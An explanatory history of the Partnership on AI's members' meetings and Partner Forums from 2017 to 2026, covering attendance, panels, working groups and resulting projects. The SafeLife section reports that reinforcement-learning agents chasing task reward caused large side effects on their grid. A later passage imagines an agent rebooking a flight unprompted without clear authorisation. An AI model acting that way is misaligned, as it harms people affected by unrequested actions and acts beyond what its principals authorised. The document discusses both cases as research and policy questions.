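# The Partnership on AI's All Partners Meetings and Partner Forums

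## What are the All Partners Meetings, and who attends them?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit organisation in which technology companies, universities, media organisations and civil-society groups (such as rights groups, unions and advocacy groups) discuss how to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. PAI calls its member organisations Partners, but the term does not imply ownership or control. From 2017 to 2020 it gathered them each autumn at an All Partners Meeting. Since 2022 it has called its member gatherings Partner Forums, and it held the latest in Geneva in July 2026.

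### PAI and its members

Researchers from Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society (PAI) on 28 September 2016 at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote on DeepMind's behalf that the companies wanted a forum for open discussion of what AI could do and what problems it raised.

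Apple was not part of the announcement of PAI. PAI's *About Us* page lists Apple among six companies behind the formal founding in late 2016, but in May 2017 PAI reported that Apple had joined the board "earlier this year", along with six directors from nonprofits. PAI therefore had five founding companies according to the announcement and six according to the later official list.

The launch statement, quoted the next day in *Partnership on AI* (Conn, 2016), gave three aims: to study and formulate best practices for AI, to advance the public's understanding of it, and to provide an open platform for discussion. By the following May, PAI had added a fourth, to encourage ambitious uses of AI for social benefit, which the research institute Data & Society repeated when it announced that it was joining. PAI says that it is not a lobbying organisation, though it offers its research to policymakers.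 Under these aims, it can produce mostly recommendations, reports and conversation.

Organisations join PAI and send people to represent them. Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, represented the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The 22 organisations that joined in May 2017 included eBay, Intel, Human Rights Watch, UNICEF and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The membership has since spread well beyond technology. The members named in PAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) include the BBC, the Associated Press, the law firm A&O Shearman, JPMorganChase and the group that runs most IKEA stores. The Korea AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body, is also named, which is unusual because officials have mostly come to the meetings as guest speakers.

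### The thematic pillars

PAI first divided its work into broad subject areas that it called thematic pillars. The *About Us* page describes six:

- Safety-critical AI concerns fields such as healthcare and transport, where a bad decision can kill, and asks how to make sure that systems which assist or replace human decision-makers are safe, trustworthy and in keeping with the preferences of the people they affect.
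- Fair, transparent and accountable AI deals with hidden assumptions and biases in data and in system design, with methods for finding and correcting them, and with systems that can explain how they reached a conclusion.
- AI, labor and the economy covers the effect of automation on jobs, and how to limit the disruption and share the gains widely without stifling competition.
- Collaborations between people and AI systems is about tools that support human judgement, for example by helping a doctor to reach a diagnosis.
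- Social and societal influences of AI takes in privacy, democracy, criminal justice and human rights, including the risk that recommendation systems manipulate opinion.
- AI and social good looks for projects in areas such as education, housing and public health.

Sources from 2017 list seven pillars. Data & Society and *Center Joins Partnership on AI* both include "Special Initiatives" as the seventh. The latter is an announcement by the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, a Californian university centre that joined that October. *The Partnership on AI* (Heer, 2018) lists six. The difference probably matters little, since the seventh heading named no subject. It may have covered schemes that PAI's board had agreed on in spring 2017, such as a fellowship for civil-society staff and a prize for the best paper on AI and society, though PAI did not say so.

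According to Heer, discussions at the first members' meeting, in Berlin in October 2017, followed the pillars, and the meeting and later surveys of members led PAI to set up working groups on the first three. Safety-critical AI also grew beyond its original description to include questions that have little to do with hospitals or cars. By 2020, PAI was running workshops on how to publish new AI research without making harm easier.

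### What a members' meeting is for

For most of the year, PAI's staff and small groups of members do the work, and most member organisations see only part of it. The annual meeting presents all of it to everyone. PAI's *All Partners Meeting 2020* (2020), the event page for the fourth meeting, says the organisers wanted to show the past year's work, present PAI's subject areas, look towards future collaborations and let members engage with one another. The second meeting had much the same plan. PAI's *Building a Community of Practice* (2018) describes a day on which board members, senior staff and the heads of working groups reviewed 2018 and previewed 2019.

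Some meetings have also included working sessions, in which members try to write or improve something together. PAI's *Co-Creating the Future of Responsible AI*, an account of the 2019 meeting, presents these sessions as where companies, academics and civil society work through disagreements to reach shared positions. This is what PAI means by calling itself multistakeholder. Topics that year included facial recognition and the documentation of machine-learning systems.

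PAI has also brought in new members around the time of the meeting. It announced 21 the week before the 2017 Berlin meeting. *New Partners To Bolster Perspective For Responsible AI* (2019) named 11 more two days before that year's meeting opened. In another announcement, PAI said an incoming group would join new projects from the next All Partners Meeting onwards.

It is less clear how much members decide at these meetings. PAI's board of directors oversees the organisation, and it chose PAI's first initiatives, including the working groups, at a two-day board retreat in Chicago before the first All Partners Meeting. The agendas for the 2023, 2024 and 2026 Partner Forums list no votes or resolutions. Members could question the leadership in an open discussion in January 2022 and at a half-hour "Partner Town Hall" in June 2023. The meetings look more like consultations than general assemblies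 through which members govern PAI.

PAI runs several other kinds of event that are easy to confuse with the members' meeting. The working groups met on their own timetable. *Fairness, Transparency and Accountable AI* (2018), from the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, records that the group on fair, transparent and accountable AI first met on 10 May 2018 at DeepMind's London office. It met again at Princeton in August. These were small project meetings, and one of the group's projects was a set of introductory papers on fairness, transparency and accountability. In November 2018 the working groups met in San Francisco the day after the All Partners Meeting, which made the two look like a single event. The Centre's notice *Building a Community of Practice* (2018) distinguishes them, reporting that its representative, Elonnai Hickok, spoke on a panel at the members'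 meeting on 14 November and helped lead the labor group's session on the 15th.

PAI's policy forums have a narrower, outward-looking purpose. PAI (2023) used its AI Policy Forum in London on 24 October 2023 to publish draft guidance on releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build many products, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. PAI had earlier stressed, in *PAI Announces Policy Steering Committee*, that industry, government officials, researchers and civil society needed to collaborate on such guidance. Other forums serve a single sector, like the one on AI in large businesses that PAI (2026) scheduled with JPMorganChase for February 2026 in New York. PAI's website labels the 2024 Partner Forum, the AI Policy Forum and several roundtables "Partner Only", so access does not clearly separate these events from the members' meeting.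 A policy forum or roundtable takes one subject, while a Partner Forum covers PAI's work as a whole.

Members can also join a quarterly online call, the Community Connect. PAI's *Q2 2025* (2025), the sign-up form for the 7 May 2025 call, describes 45 minutes of news about current projects, introductions to other members and "off-the-record thinking from PAI leadership". PAI now uses the calls to report some of the news it used to hold until the annual meeting.

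### Admission

The clearest statement of who may attend is the application form for the 2025 Partner Forum, *2025 PAI Partner Forum* (2025). It calls PAI a "Partner-first organization" and says that PAI confirms members automatically. Anyone else may apply, but PAI reviews those applications as they arrive and does not guarantee a place. The Community Connect form has the same rule.

This is slightly inconsistent with PAI's *Partner Forum* (2025) page, which calls the same event "invitation only". In practice, an outsider could ask for an invitation, and PAI decided whether to give one. PAI has published no criteria for choosing whom to invite.

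Non-members also attend, often as speakers. The Gates Foundation, which is not among the members named in the 2025 annual report, supplied speakers in 2025 and 2026. Officials from the Singapore government and the European Commission were on the programme in 2023. For Geneva, PAI (2026) invited nonprofits, technology companies, philanthropic institutions and policymakers, and said it wanted "senior leaders" in an intimate setting. This invitation was narrower than the one for the 2019 meeting in London, which more than 200 people attended.

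Some sessions are open only to invited attendees. According to the agenda on PAI's *Partner Forum* page for June 2023, everyone attending could join the main panels, but a policy lunch and seven parallel working sessions on the first full afternoon were by invitation only. Those working sessions dealt with PAI's unfinished projects, including shared safety protocols for large AI models, and gave participants their most direct chance to shape a document.

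### The editions from 2017 to 2026

| Name | Date | Place | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Partners Meeting (1st) | Week of 23 October 2017 | Berlin | In person |
| All Partners Meeting (2nd) | 14 November 2018 | San Francisco | In person, one day |
| All Partners Meeting (3rd) | 26–27 September 2019 | London | In person, two days |
| All Partners Meeting (4th) | 7–9 October 2020 | Online | Live town halls and recorded talks |
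| *Name changes after 2020* | | | |
| Partner Perspectives | 1 December 2021 | Online | Short event: one-hour discussion |
| PAI Perspectives: A Partner Forum | 25–27 January 2022 | Online | Short event: three sessions for different time zones |
| Partner Forum | 27–29 June 2023 | San Francisco | In person, main sessions also on Zoom |
| Partner Forum | 4 December 2024 | Seattle | In person, one day |
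| Partner Forum | 21 October 2025 | San Francisco | In person, one day |
| Partner Forum | 6 July 2026 | Geneva | In person, late afternoon and evening |

The Berlin gathering seems to have been named an "All Partners Meeting" mainly in hindsight. Heer called it a "kick-off meeting", and an Xconomy news report from the time, *Partnership on AI Taps Obama Administration Tech Adviser as Director*, called it an "inaugural workshop". PAI numbered the 2018 meeting as the second, which makes Berlin the first.

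The list includes two online events held after 2020 because they kept members in touch between the old series and the new one, but neither was a conference. PAI's *Partner Perspectives* (2021) advertised a one-hour Zoom event with four panellists. PAI's *PAI Perspectives* (2022) records that the following month chief executive Rebecca Finlay presented a five-year plan in three sessions, each with a representative of a different member company. This was an early use of the name Partner Forum. The change came during a wider reset. In PAI's *Envisioning the Next 5 Years in AI*, Finlay says members had told her PAI needed to "renew and redefine its partnership" with them. PAI appears to have held no full-length members' meeting between October 2020 and June 2023.

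The meetings have become less regular too. PAI wrote in *From Insight to Impact* (2020) that members met "each fall", but since then the Forums have taken place in June, December, October and July, with more than 17 months between San Francisco and Seattle. They have also become shorter. The 2023 Forum ran from a Tuesday evening to a Thursday lunch, while the Geneva programme took about two hours, followed by drinks and informal conversation. Neither the Geneva agenda nor the Seattle agenda on PAI's *Partner Forum* page includes a working session.

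### The public record

Almost all public information about these meetings comes from PAI, which publishes agendas beforehand and blog posts afterwards. The agendas list the scheduled speakers and their topics, but not what they said. The posts are the host's own summaries. *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026), PAI's account of the Geneva meeting, attributes most remarks to "one organization" or "another speaker", so a reader cannot tell whether a given argument came from a company, a union or a government. The 2025 event page at one stage contained unfinished template text praising the previous year's "speakers from X, Y, and Z".

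Accounts not written by PAI are few and brief, and nearly all come from members. Some are useful for checking facts. PAI's post gives the date of the third meeting only as "the end of September", and the exact dates come from a short notice by the Joint Center, a US think tank that sent two policy directors. Members' accounts are weaker evidence of how the discussions went, because each member has a tie to PAI. In an article announcing that the Markkula Center had just joined, Brian Green, who represented it in Berlin, wrote that an ethical ideal was "the driving force" uniting the participants. Xconomy, which had no such tie, covered the Berlin meeting in one sentence.

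## What happened at the four All Partners Meetings, from 2017 to 2020?

When PAI's members first met in October 2017, the organisation had a board, a list of thematic pillars and an executive director announced the week before. By the fourth meeting, three years later, it had its own research staff, and much of the programme consisted of reports on their projects.

### Berlin, October 2017

PAI announced Terah Lyons as its founding executive director at the same time as it announced the 21 new members. Lyons had advised the US government's chief technology officer and helped run the White House's Future of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, and she came to PAI from a fellowship at Mozilla. Xconomy reported that the announcement and the meeting were in the same week, but PAI wrote that the Berlin meeting would be "next week".

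The 21 new members brought the total to 53. Seventeen were nonprofits or academic bodies, including Amnesty International, the free-expression group Article 19 and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. The other four were the companies Accenture, Affectiva, Element AI and Nvidia.

PAI gave Lyons the immediate jobs of forming a steering committee of advisers from different sectors, setting priorities within each pillar, and establishing working groups. The board and members were to begin this work in Berlin. Participants' accounts don't include an attendance figure or the names of speakers on the programme. The clearest result Heer reported was the working groups, which also drew on later surveys of members. About six months passed before the first group met.

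### The first three working groups

PAI launched the groups within about a month of each other, in three cities. Each group had one co-chair from a company and one from a nonprofit or a university.

- The group on AI, labor and the economy met first, in New York. In PAI's *"AI, Labor, and the Economy" Working Group launches in New York City*, which PAI posted on 25 April 2018, the co-chairs are Elonnai Hickok of the Centre for Internet and Society and Michael Chui of the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm. More than 25 organisations took part.
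- The group on fair, transparent and accountable AI met in London on 10 May. It had 70 members, according to PAI's *"Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI" Working Group launches in London*, and its co-chairs were Verity Harding of DeepMind and Edward Felten of Princeton.
- The safety-critical AI group met at Microsoft in San Francisco on 24 May, under Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft. In PAI's *"Safety-Critical AI" Working Group launches in San Francisco*, the possible projects include a toolkit for engineers, a review of existing safety-critical systems, and more open-source collaboration on safety.

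By August 2018, when PAI released the groups' founding documents in *Working Group Charters*, the three had more than 150 members between them.

Heer belonged to the fairness group and described four projects that came out of the London meeting. "Papers" was the set of introductory texts on fairness, transparency and accountability, which Heer said should go beyond definitions and help member organisations think about these problems in their own work. "Case Studies" would collect examples of people dealing with such problems and develop a framework for analysing them. "Grand Challenges" would set up competitions on fairness or endorse existing ones. "Diverse Voices" would look for ways to bring under-represented communities into technology policy. Heer noted that many companies wanted to deploy AI ethically but were unsure how to reach the people it would affect.

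All four were still in progress when Heer wrote. The labor group did complete PAI's *AI, Labor, and Economy Case Studies Compendium*, a collection of case studies about AI in workplaces. In the preface, PAI warned readers not to take the compendium as the view of any particular organisation or person in the group. Evidently, a group this varied could publish research together without its members having to endorse it, but that is a weaker result than the agreed best practices PAI had set out to produce.

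### San Francisco, November 2018

The second meeting took place on Wednesday 14 November 2018, and the working groups met the next day. PAI wrote that representatives came from its "80+ member organizations", but did not say how many people attended.

The Wednesday was mostly talks. Besides the review of 2018 and the preview of 2019, board members, staff, new members and outside experts spoke about how to design a global organisation with such different members, and about models of economic growth that would share AI's benefits broadly. PAI named none of these speakers. Members' notices identify two people who spoke that month, Hickok and the Joint Center's president, Spencer Overton. Overton presented early results from a survey on racial differences in how American workers see the future of work. The Joint Center did not say whether he spoke on the Wednesday or in a group session.

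On the Thursday, PAI launched two more working groups. One, on collaborations between people and AI systems, would study how to make AI an effective aid to humans. The other, on the social and societal influences of AI, would start with AI and the media, including synthetic media (audio, images and video that software generates or alters).

Both subjects led to work by PAI within a year. Its blog has posts on a steering committee for AI and media integrity, dated 5 September 2019, and on research into collaboration between people and AI, dated 25 September, the day before the next All Partners Meeting. The social-influences group also took part in an early exercise on publishing risky research, which became one of the main subjects in London.

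### London, September 2019

Sources differ on when the London meeting took place. The Joint Center, whose staff attended, gave 26–27 September. This is consistent with *Why We're Creating a Dedicated Research Fellowship to Advance Diversity and Inclusion* (2019), dated 27 September, in which PAI wrote that DeepMind had "today" made a donation for a fellowship introduced at the meeting. AI and Faith, in *Partnership on AI Announces New Partners at Annual Meeting in London*, gave 24 September. That is the date on PAI's online announcement of 11 new members, which does not mention the meeting, so AI and Faith probably confused the two dates.

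PAI called the London meeting the third in its blog post but the "second-annual" in its 2019 annual report, perhaps because someone didn't count the Berlin meeting.

More than 200 people came to the venue in Shoreditch, a London district with many technology companies. Eleven new members brought PAI's membership to 100 organisations. The new members included the Mozilla Foundation, the accountancy firm EY, and United for Respect, which represents low-paid service workers. AI and Faith, which wants religious voices in debates about AI ethics, complained that none of the 11 had a link to a faith and that only two existing members did. It had been pressing PAI's leadership on this since March.

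In an opening conversation, Angela Glover Blackwell of the research institute PolicyLink, who had joined PAI's board that spring, and Dinah PoKempner of Human Rights Watch discussed what rights work could contribute to AI. Blackwell described the "curb cut effect", in which a measure for one vulnerable group helps everybody. The name comes from the ramps that cities cut into pavements for wheelchair users, which also help people with prams and suitcases. The head of New Zealand's AI Forum, who attended, wrote in its newsletter that civil rights was a theme of many presentations.

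#### The "productive disagreements" panels

Rumman Chowdhury of Accenture moderated a series of panels that PAI designed to bring out "productive disagreements" among its members. On the worker wellbeing panel, Christina Colclough of UNI Global, an international federation of service-sector unions, discussed productivity, wellbeing, digital transformation and ageing societies with Pavel Abdur-Rahman of IBM and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories.

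Another panel discussed whether researchers should publish AI work that others could misuse. Publishing lets outsiders check and build on results, but it also gives those results to people with bad intentions. The speakers were Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute and Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Both institutes study the risks of advanced AI. PAI's account lists no company speaker on this panel, although companies had to make many of these publication decisions.

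PAI had been working on the question for about six months. In February 2019 OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and had at first withheld the full trained model for fear of misuse. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes a dinner that PAI and OpenAI hosted in early March. Guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and had to decide whether to release the paper, code, data and trained model for a breakthrough in, for example, generating video or automatically finding software flaws.

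Three practical points came out of it:

- Withholding a result may delay similar research by only a few months or years, since other laboratories could be making the same progress and choose to publish. It may make more sense to treat a review as a way of delaying publication while people prepare defences.
- Computer security offers a partial model. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker and allow time for a repair before they publish. But no single maker can repair a problem like convincing fake video.
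- It is easier to prevent harm when choosing and designing a project than when it is finished.

Afterwards, 20 AI researchers answered a short survey. Some thought openness remained the best rule in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and some wanted sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field was going to restrict openness, it should do so under common standards rather than leave each organisation to invent its own. The sample was small and, as Leibowicz and colleagues acknowledged, unscientific. OpenAI then began a research collaboration with PAI on publication norms, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

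PAI's account of the London meeting lists the panels' subjects and speakers but not what the speakers argued, so it is hard to judge how much anyone disagreed or whether anyone changed their mind.

#### Criminal justice, facial recognition and documentation

Eckersley, by then PAI's director of research, moderated a panel on algorithms in criminal justice. Some courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing, and PAI had published requirements for jurisdictions that use such tools. The panellists included William Isaac of DeepMind and Alice Xiang of PAI. A related working session discussed the broader use of algorithms to rank and score people.

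Other working sessions covered facial recognition and media integrity, which PAI called "lightning rod issues". In a conversation about sensors in public places, Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and PAI's Lisa Dyer discussed how the same technology can be described as a smart city or a surveillance state. A panel on AI and the media included people from the BBC, the human-rights video group WITNESS and the anti-misinformation group First Draft, along with two people from Facebook, one of whom moderated. At the time, PAI was supporting a deepfake detection competition due to start in 2020.

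A panel and a working session on documentation covered ABOUT ML, a PAI project on how developers should record what went into a machine-learning system and how it works, so that others can examine it. The panellists included Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research, Meg Mitchell of Google, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Deb Raji of PAI. The sessions let members comment on the project before it was finished, and PAI was still running it in 2021.

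#### The DeepMind fellowship

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, made the main announcement in an on-stage conversation with Lyons. DeepMind was giving PAI £250,000 for a research fellowship on diversity and inclusion in AI. PAI would first consult its members on the research topic, then recruit a fellow and publish the results.

PAI hired Jeffrey Brown, a psychologist at Minnesota State University, Mankato, the following year. PAI disclosed in *Researching Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion in the Field of AI* that DeepMind had helped search for and screen the candidates. DeepMind, which employs AI teams itself, paid for the study of such teams and had some say in who would carry it out.

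### Online, October 2020

PAI held the fourth meeting online from 7 to 9 October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Before the meeting, it released a welcome talk by Lyons and prerecorded "Spotlight Talks" on its subject areas. It used the three days for live town halls, which members joined through a conference app. PAI did not publish an attendance figure.

At the town halls, PAI's staff reported on detecting and labelling manipulated media, on fairness and criminal justice, and on workshops about publishing research. They also presented a framework, still in preparation, for sharing AI's economic gains, and two new projects, one comparing AI with other high-stakes technologies and the other on responsible sourcing in the AI industry. Sourcing matters because AI companies often use outside workers for tasks such as labelling images and text for training. Samasource, which had joined PAI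 in 2019, sells this kind of work.

#### SafeLife

The most technical item was a public leaderboard for SafeLife, which PAI had first released in December 2019. SafeLife tests whether an AI system can do its job without causing needless damage. In *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*, Wainwright (2020) gave the example of a household robot sent to fetch coffee. Its owner wants good coffee quickly but does not want the robot to step on the cat, and nobody can list in advance everything a robot should leave alone.

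SafeLife turns this problem into a game. It uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, in which simple rules determine whether each cell in a grid lives or dies at the next step, depending on its neighbours. A small disturbance can spread a long way. In *Getting Started with SafeLife*, Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for tracking machine-learning experiments, described three kinds of task: building patterns, destroying them and navigating through them. The software generates new levels for training, but the benchmark is a fixed set of 100 puzzles. It measures how well an agent (the program that plays) completes its task and how much it disturbs the rest of the grid. Weights & Biases hosted the leaderboard.

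In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) trained agents with proximal policy optimization, a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The agents became good at their tasks but tended to cause large side effects, which is not very surprising, since they were pursuing the reward for the task. The result is most useful as a baseline, because other researchers could now try a different training method and see whether it caused less damage and how much it reduced performance. Wainwright posted the leaderboard on 9 October, the last day of the meeting.

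Doing well at SafeLife would be limited evidence of safety. The grid game clearly separates the task from everything else, but people often disagree about which side effects of a real system matter.

### What came of the projects in 2021 and 2022

#### Publishing risky research

PAI published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) on 6 May 2021. It contains six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

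| Who should act | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report more information in papers; make it normal to discuss the consequences of research |
| Research leaders | Review possible consequences earlier in a project; commend researchers who identify harmful ones |
| Conferences and journals | Include consequences in peer review; set up a separate process for judging papers by risk |

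The additional information for papers has three parts: what the work contributes and why the researchers did it, what its consequences might be, and how much computing power it used. PAI reasoned that researchers have a greater duty to think about the effects of larger advances. If a technique has obvious dangers, as video alteration does, the paper should also mention legitimate uses and possible defences.

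These recommendations asked researchers to think about harm earlier and to write down their conclusions, and mostly avoided the question the dinner guests had faced, of whether to release a particular system. People could accept the recommendations without agreeing on how open the field should be. PAI said it had found no consensus. Some researchers it consulted saw the consequences of their work as outside their job, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. PAI also listed ways its advice could backfire, including a false sense of security and limits on scientific openness.

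The All Partners Meetings were one part of this process. PAI based the paper on two years of events and highlighted a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and another held with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. PAI also studied how biologists and computer-security researchers handle dangerous findings.

#### Shared prosperity

The economic framework that members heard about in October 2020 became *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity: an Agenda*, which PAI listed on its website in 2021. It came from the AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative, part of PAI's labor programme under Katya Klinova. According to GovAI's *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*, the programme looked for ways to steer AI progress towards more equal opportunity and to improve working conditions along the AI supply chain.

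This was more ambitious than the labor group's original aim in 2018, which was to study AI's effects on work and guide its adoption. The word "redesigning" implies that developers should also change which kinds of AI they build.

#### Why workers leave AI teams

The fellowship took longest. Its study, *After the Offer* (Brown, 2022), came out on 13 April 2022, two and a half years after Hassabis's announcement. Brown asked why people from under-represented groups left technology companies after being hired. The companies had often blamed their lack of diversity on a shortage of qualified applicants.

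Brown recruited participants mainly in autumn 2020 and spring 2021 and interviewed them by video, usually for 45 minutes to an hour. The participants were members of AI teams who identified with a minority or marginalised group, managers of AI teams, and people who worked on diversity in technology organisations. Other researchers helped sort the answers into themes and settle disagreements about them.

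People who had left, or wanted to leave, described toxic workplaces, prejudice and a lack of opportunities to develop. One compared a former team to "a war zone" in which colleagues tore each other down to get ahead. Managers could make things much better or much worse, and some participants stayed because a manager had built a supportive team inside a less welcoming organisation. Brown also found that the work of making a workplace more inclusive fell mostly on minority staff, who usually got no professional reward for it.

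Brown recommended that organisations support employee resource groups (staff networks for people with a shared identity), appoint more diverse managers, make diversity training more specific and connect it to AI work, and change values that favour white men. Brown acknowledged that each proposal has limits. For example, employee resource groups help their members but will not necessarily make a company's AI more inclusive.

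The study does not seem to have gone easy on employers, even though DeepMind had a role in choosing the fellow. The method is a bigger limitation. PAI found participants through its own members and contacts, and people with strong views may have been more willing to talk. There was also no comparison group of AI workers from majority backgrounds. The interviews therefore show what drove these participants away, but not how common each reason is or how much it differs from the reasons other people leave.

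## What have the Partner Forums done since 2021?

While Brown was still interviewing AI workers, PAI appointed Rebecca Finlay as CEO and began a review of its first years. In *Rebecca Finlay named as CEO*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who chaired PAI's board at the time, told members that the board had unanimously chosen her after an international search. Finlay had been on the board since early 2020 and acting executive director since February 2021. In *PAI Begins Strategic 5-Year Review and Requests Partner Input*, PAI said it wanted to find out where it had had an impact and where to focus for the next five years.

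### The online events of 2021 and 2022

PAI presented the results of the review online. Three of the four panellists at the December 2021 discussion came from nonprofits (Meedan, Data & Society and PolicyLink) and the fourth from IBM. Finlay told them that bringing different groups together was "perhaps more challenging than when PAI first launched", and named four things PAI wanted to contribute to by about 2026:

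- an international and inclusive community of members
- a better-informed public
- new public policy from governments
- changes in what members and others actually do

PAI would judge itself by whether it held timely meetings that included the people most at risk from AI, published influential guidance, and produced research that tracked progress in members' practices. The research was the most demanding of the three, because PAI would have to report on its own members.

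At the three sessions in January 2022, Finlay discussed the plan with Joohyung Lee of Samsung, Jennifer Bernal of DeepMind and Ashok Srivastava of Intuit. PAI also presented its criteria for taking on new projects and ended each session with members' questions and a survey.

No record of an in-person members' meeting in 2022 has turned up. The 2022 entries in the ten-year timeline on PAI's *Progress Through Partnership* page are about organisations using or citing PAI's guidance. The timeline is weak evidence that no meeting took place, though, since it leaves out the 2023, 2024 and 2025 Forums, which did take place.

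### San Francisco, June 2023

By the time members met in person again, ChatGPT had made generative AI (software that produces text, images and other media) familiar to the public. The Forum's theme was "Generative Community Building". On the opening panel, Horvitz, Jenny Toomey of the Ford Foundation and Andrea Dehlendorf of United for Respect discussed how members could respond together to generative AI.

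According to PAI's *The Future of Responsible AI* (2023), more than 100 representatives attended over the three days. The *PAI Annual Report 2023* (2024) says "100+ partners", which would mean more than 100 organisations. The first version seems more likely, since the second would mean that most of the membership attended.

Synthetic media had its own panel. PAI's agenda gave two examples of why the subject was difficult. The BBC had used AI to replace the faces of protesters in Hong Kong so it could report on them without exposing them. A fake image of smoke rising from the Pentagon had briefly pushed down the stock market. Bruce MacCormack of the Canadian broadcaster CBC said news organisations had needed technical partners and people who understood the effects on marginalised communities, and that PAI had arranged many of the conversations with them.

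PAI's framework for synthetic media had started that February with ten supporters. PAI announced on 14 June that Meta and Microsoft were joining, and on 14 July that Google was joining too. The Forum took place between the two announcements, but PAI did not credit it with either.

The mood was fairly optimistic. Vinhcent Le, a board member of California's privacy regulator, was encouraged that policymakers were "not 10 years behind the curve here". Horvitz could not recall as much reflection about any earlier disruptive technology. Both were talking about how early the discussion had started, not whether it was changing what companies built.

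#### The Global Task Force for Inclusive AI

PAI's main announcement was the membership of the Global Task Force for Inclusive AI, a group from technology companies, universities and civil society that would look at how to involve the public in AI development. According to its timeline, PAI had announced the task force in 2021, well over a year before it named the first members. The members met privately on the Wednesday afternoon, and PAI introduced them to the whole Forum on the Thursday.

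At the introduction, Stacy Hobson of IBM said that having someone from each community in the room is not enough, and that companies have to gather people's views without being "extractive", which means taking their time and knowledge and giving nothing back. Another speaker, task force member Wilneida Negrón of Coworker.org, wanted communities to have the power to hold companies to whatever a consultation finds. This goes much further than Hobson's point, because a company can listen carefully and still ignore what it hears.

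In April 2025 PAI published guidance to help developers engage the public. Judging by its title, the guidance covers the first problem, but meeting Negrón's demand would require authority over the companies, which PAI does not have.

#### Shared safety protocols for large models

One of the seven closed working sessions was called "Advancing Adoption of Shared Protocols for Large-scale AI Model Safety". Its subject is very close to that of PAI's later *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, and the dates fit:

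| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | PAI holds a workshop to start developing the guidance |
| 28 June | The closed session on shared protocols meets at the Forum |
| July | PAI sets up a working group to develop the guidance |
| 25 July | PAI publicly calls on model providers to develop guardrails with civil society and academia |
| October | PAI publishes the draft guidance |

The session probably had something to do with the guidance, but the link is not documented. The agenda does not mention the guidance, and the annual report's month-by-month list includes the Forum in June but not the session. PAI has not published who attended or what they proposed, so outsiders can't tell whether the discussion changed the guidance's text.

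The finished document is a framework for companies that provide AI models, and covers development and release. PAI says it applies to a range of models and is meant to adapt as their abilities and uses change.

### Seattle, December 2024

The next Forum, at Seattle's Museum of Pop Culture on 4 December 2024, had the theme "AI in Practice". Horvitz opened it in conversation with Finlay and said that no other technology would affect our grandchildren as much as AI.

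#### Inclusion and public engagement

PAI's *2025 Priorities for the PAI Community* (2024) lists inclusion as the first of three themes. Jeffrey Jimenez-Kurlander of the Surdna Foundation objected that people in boardrooms were making decisions for millions of others without involving the affected communities. Ariana Aboulafia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, asked developers to consider disabled people from the start, in system design and data collection.

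Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, described several people whom AI systems had harmed, including a woman whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and said they had all been "digitally invisible". If a group barely appears in the data, a system is more likely to make mistakes about its members, and they are also less likely to join the discussion about fixing it. Turner Lee therefore argued that fair access to digital technology has to come before fairness in AI.

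On public engagement, Polina Zvyagina of Meta saw a chance to explain how AI works. Sam Gregory of WITNESS was more worried, because people kept wrongly attributing things to AI and experts could not consistently tell the public what the technology could and could not do. IKEA's Tania Dias described a narrower kind of engagement, in which the company trained its own workforce to understand and use AI.

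#### What counts as an AI agent?

One panel tried to define and classify AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. The proposed criteria included an agent's autonomy and its effects on society. William Bartholomew of Microsoft said an agent might decide for itself when to act, or might take on a task and complete it.

These are different abilities. A program that books a whole trip on request has the second but not the first. A program that notices a cancelled flight and rebooks it unprompted has both, and also raises the question of who authorised the purchase. PAI did not report that the panel agreed on a classification.

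Lama Nachman of Intel, who had worked with the physicist Stephen Hawking, was interested in what agents could do for disabled people. With an agent, a user could express an intention and leave the individual actions to the software. Kathy Baxter said that Salesforce had updated its existing charter for responsible AI when generative AI appeared, and again for agents.

#### What PAI announced, and what followed

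PAI (2024) announced the SAIGE Fund, which would pay for an international group of experts to advise PAI on AI safety and help set its agenda. Microsoft provided the founding gift in honour of Horvitz, but PAI did not state the amount. The group, called the SAIGE Council, started on 29 October 2025, almost eleven months after the announcement.

PAI also gave its first Changemakers Awards, for leadership in responsible AI, to Horvitz, Angela Glover Blackwell, Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation. All four had served on PAI's board, so the awards were partly a thank-you to former directors.

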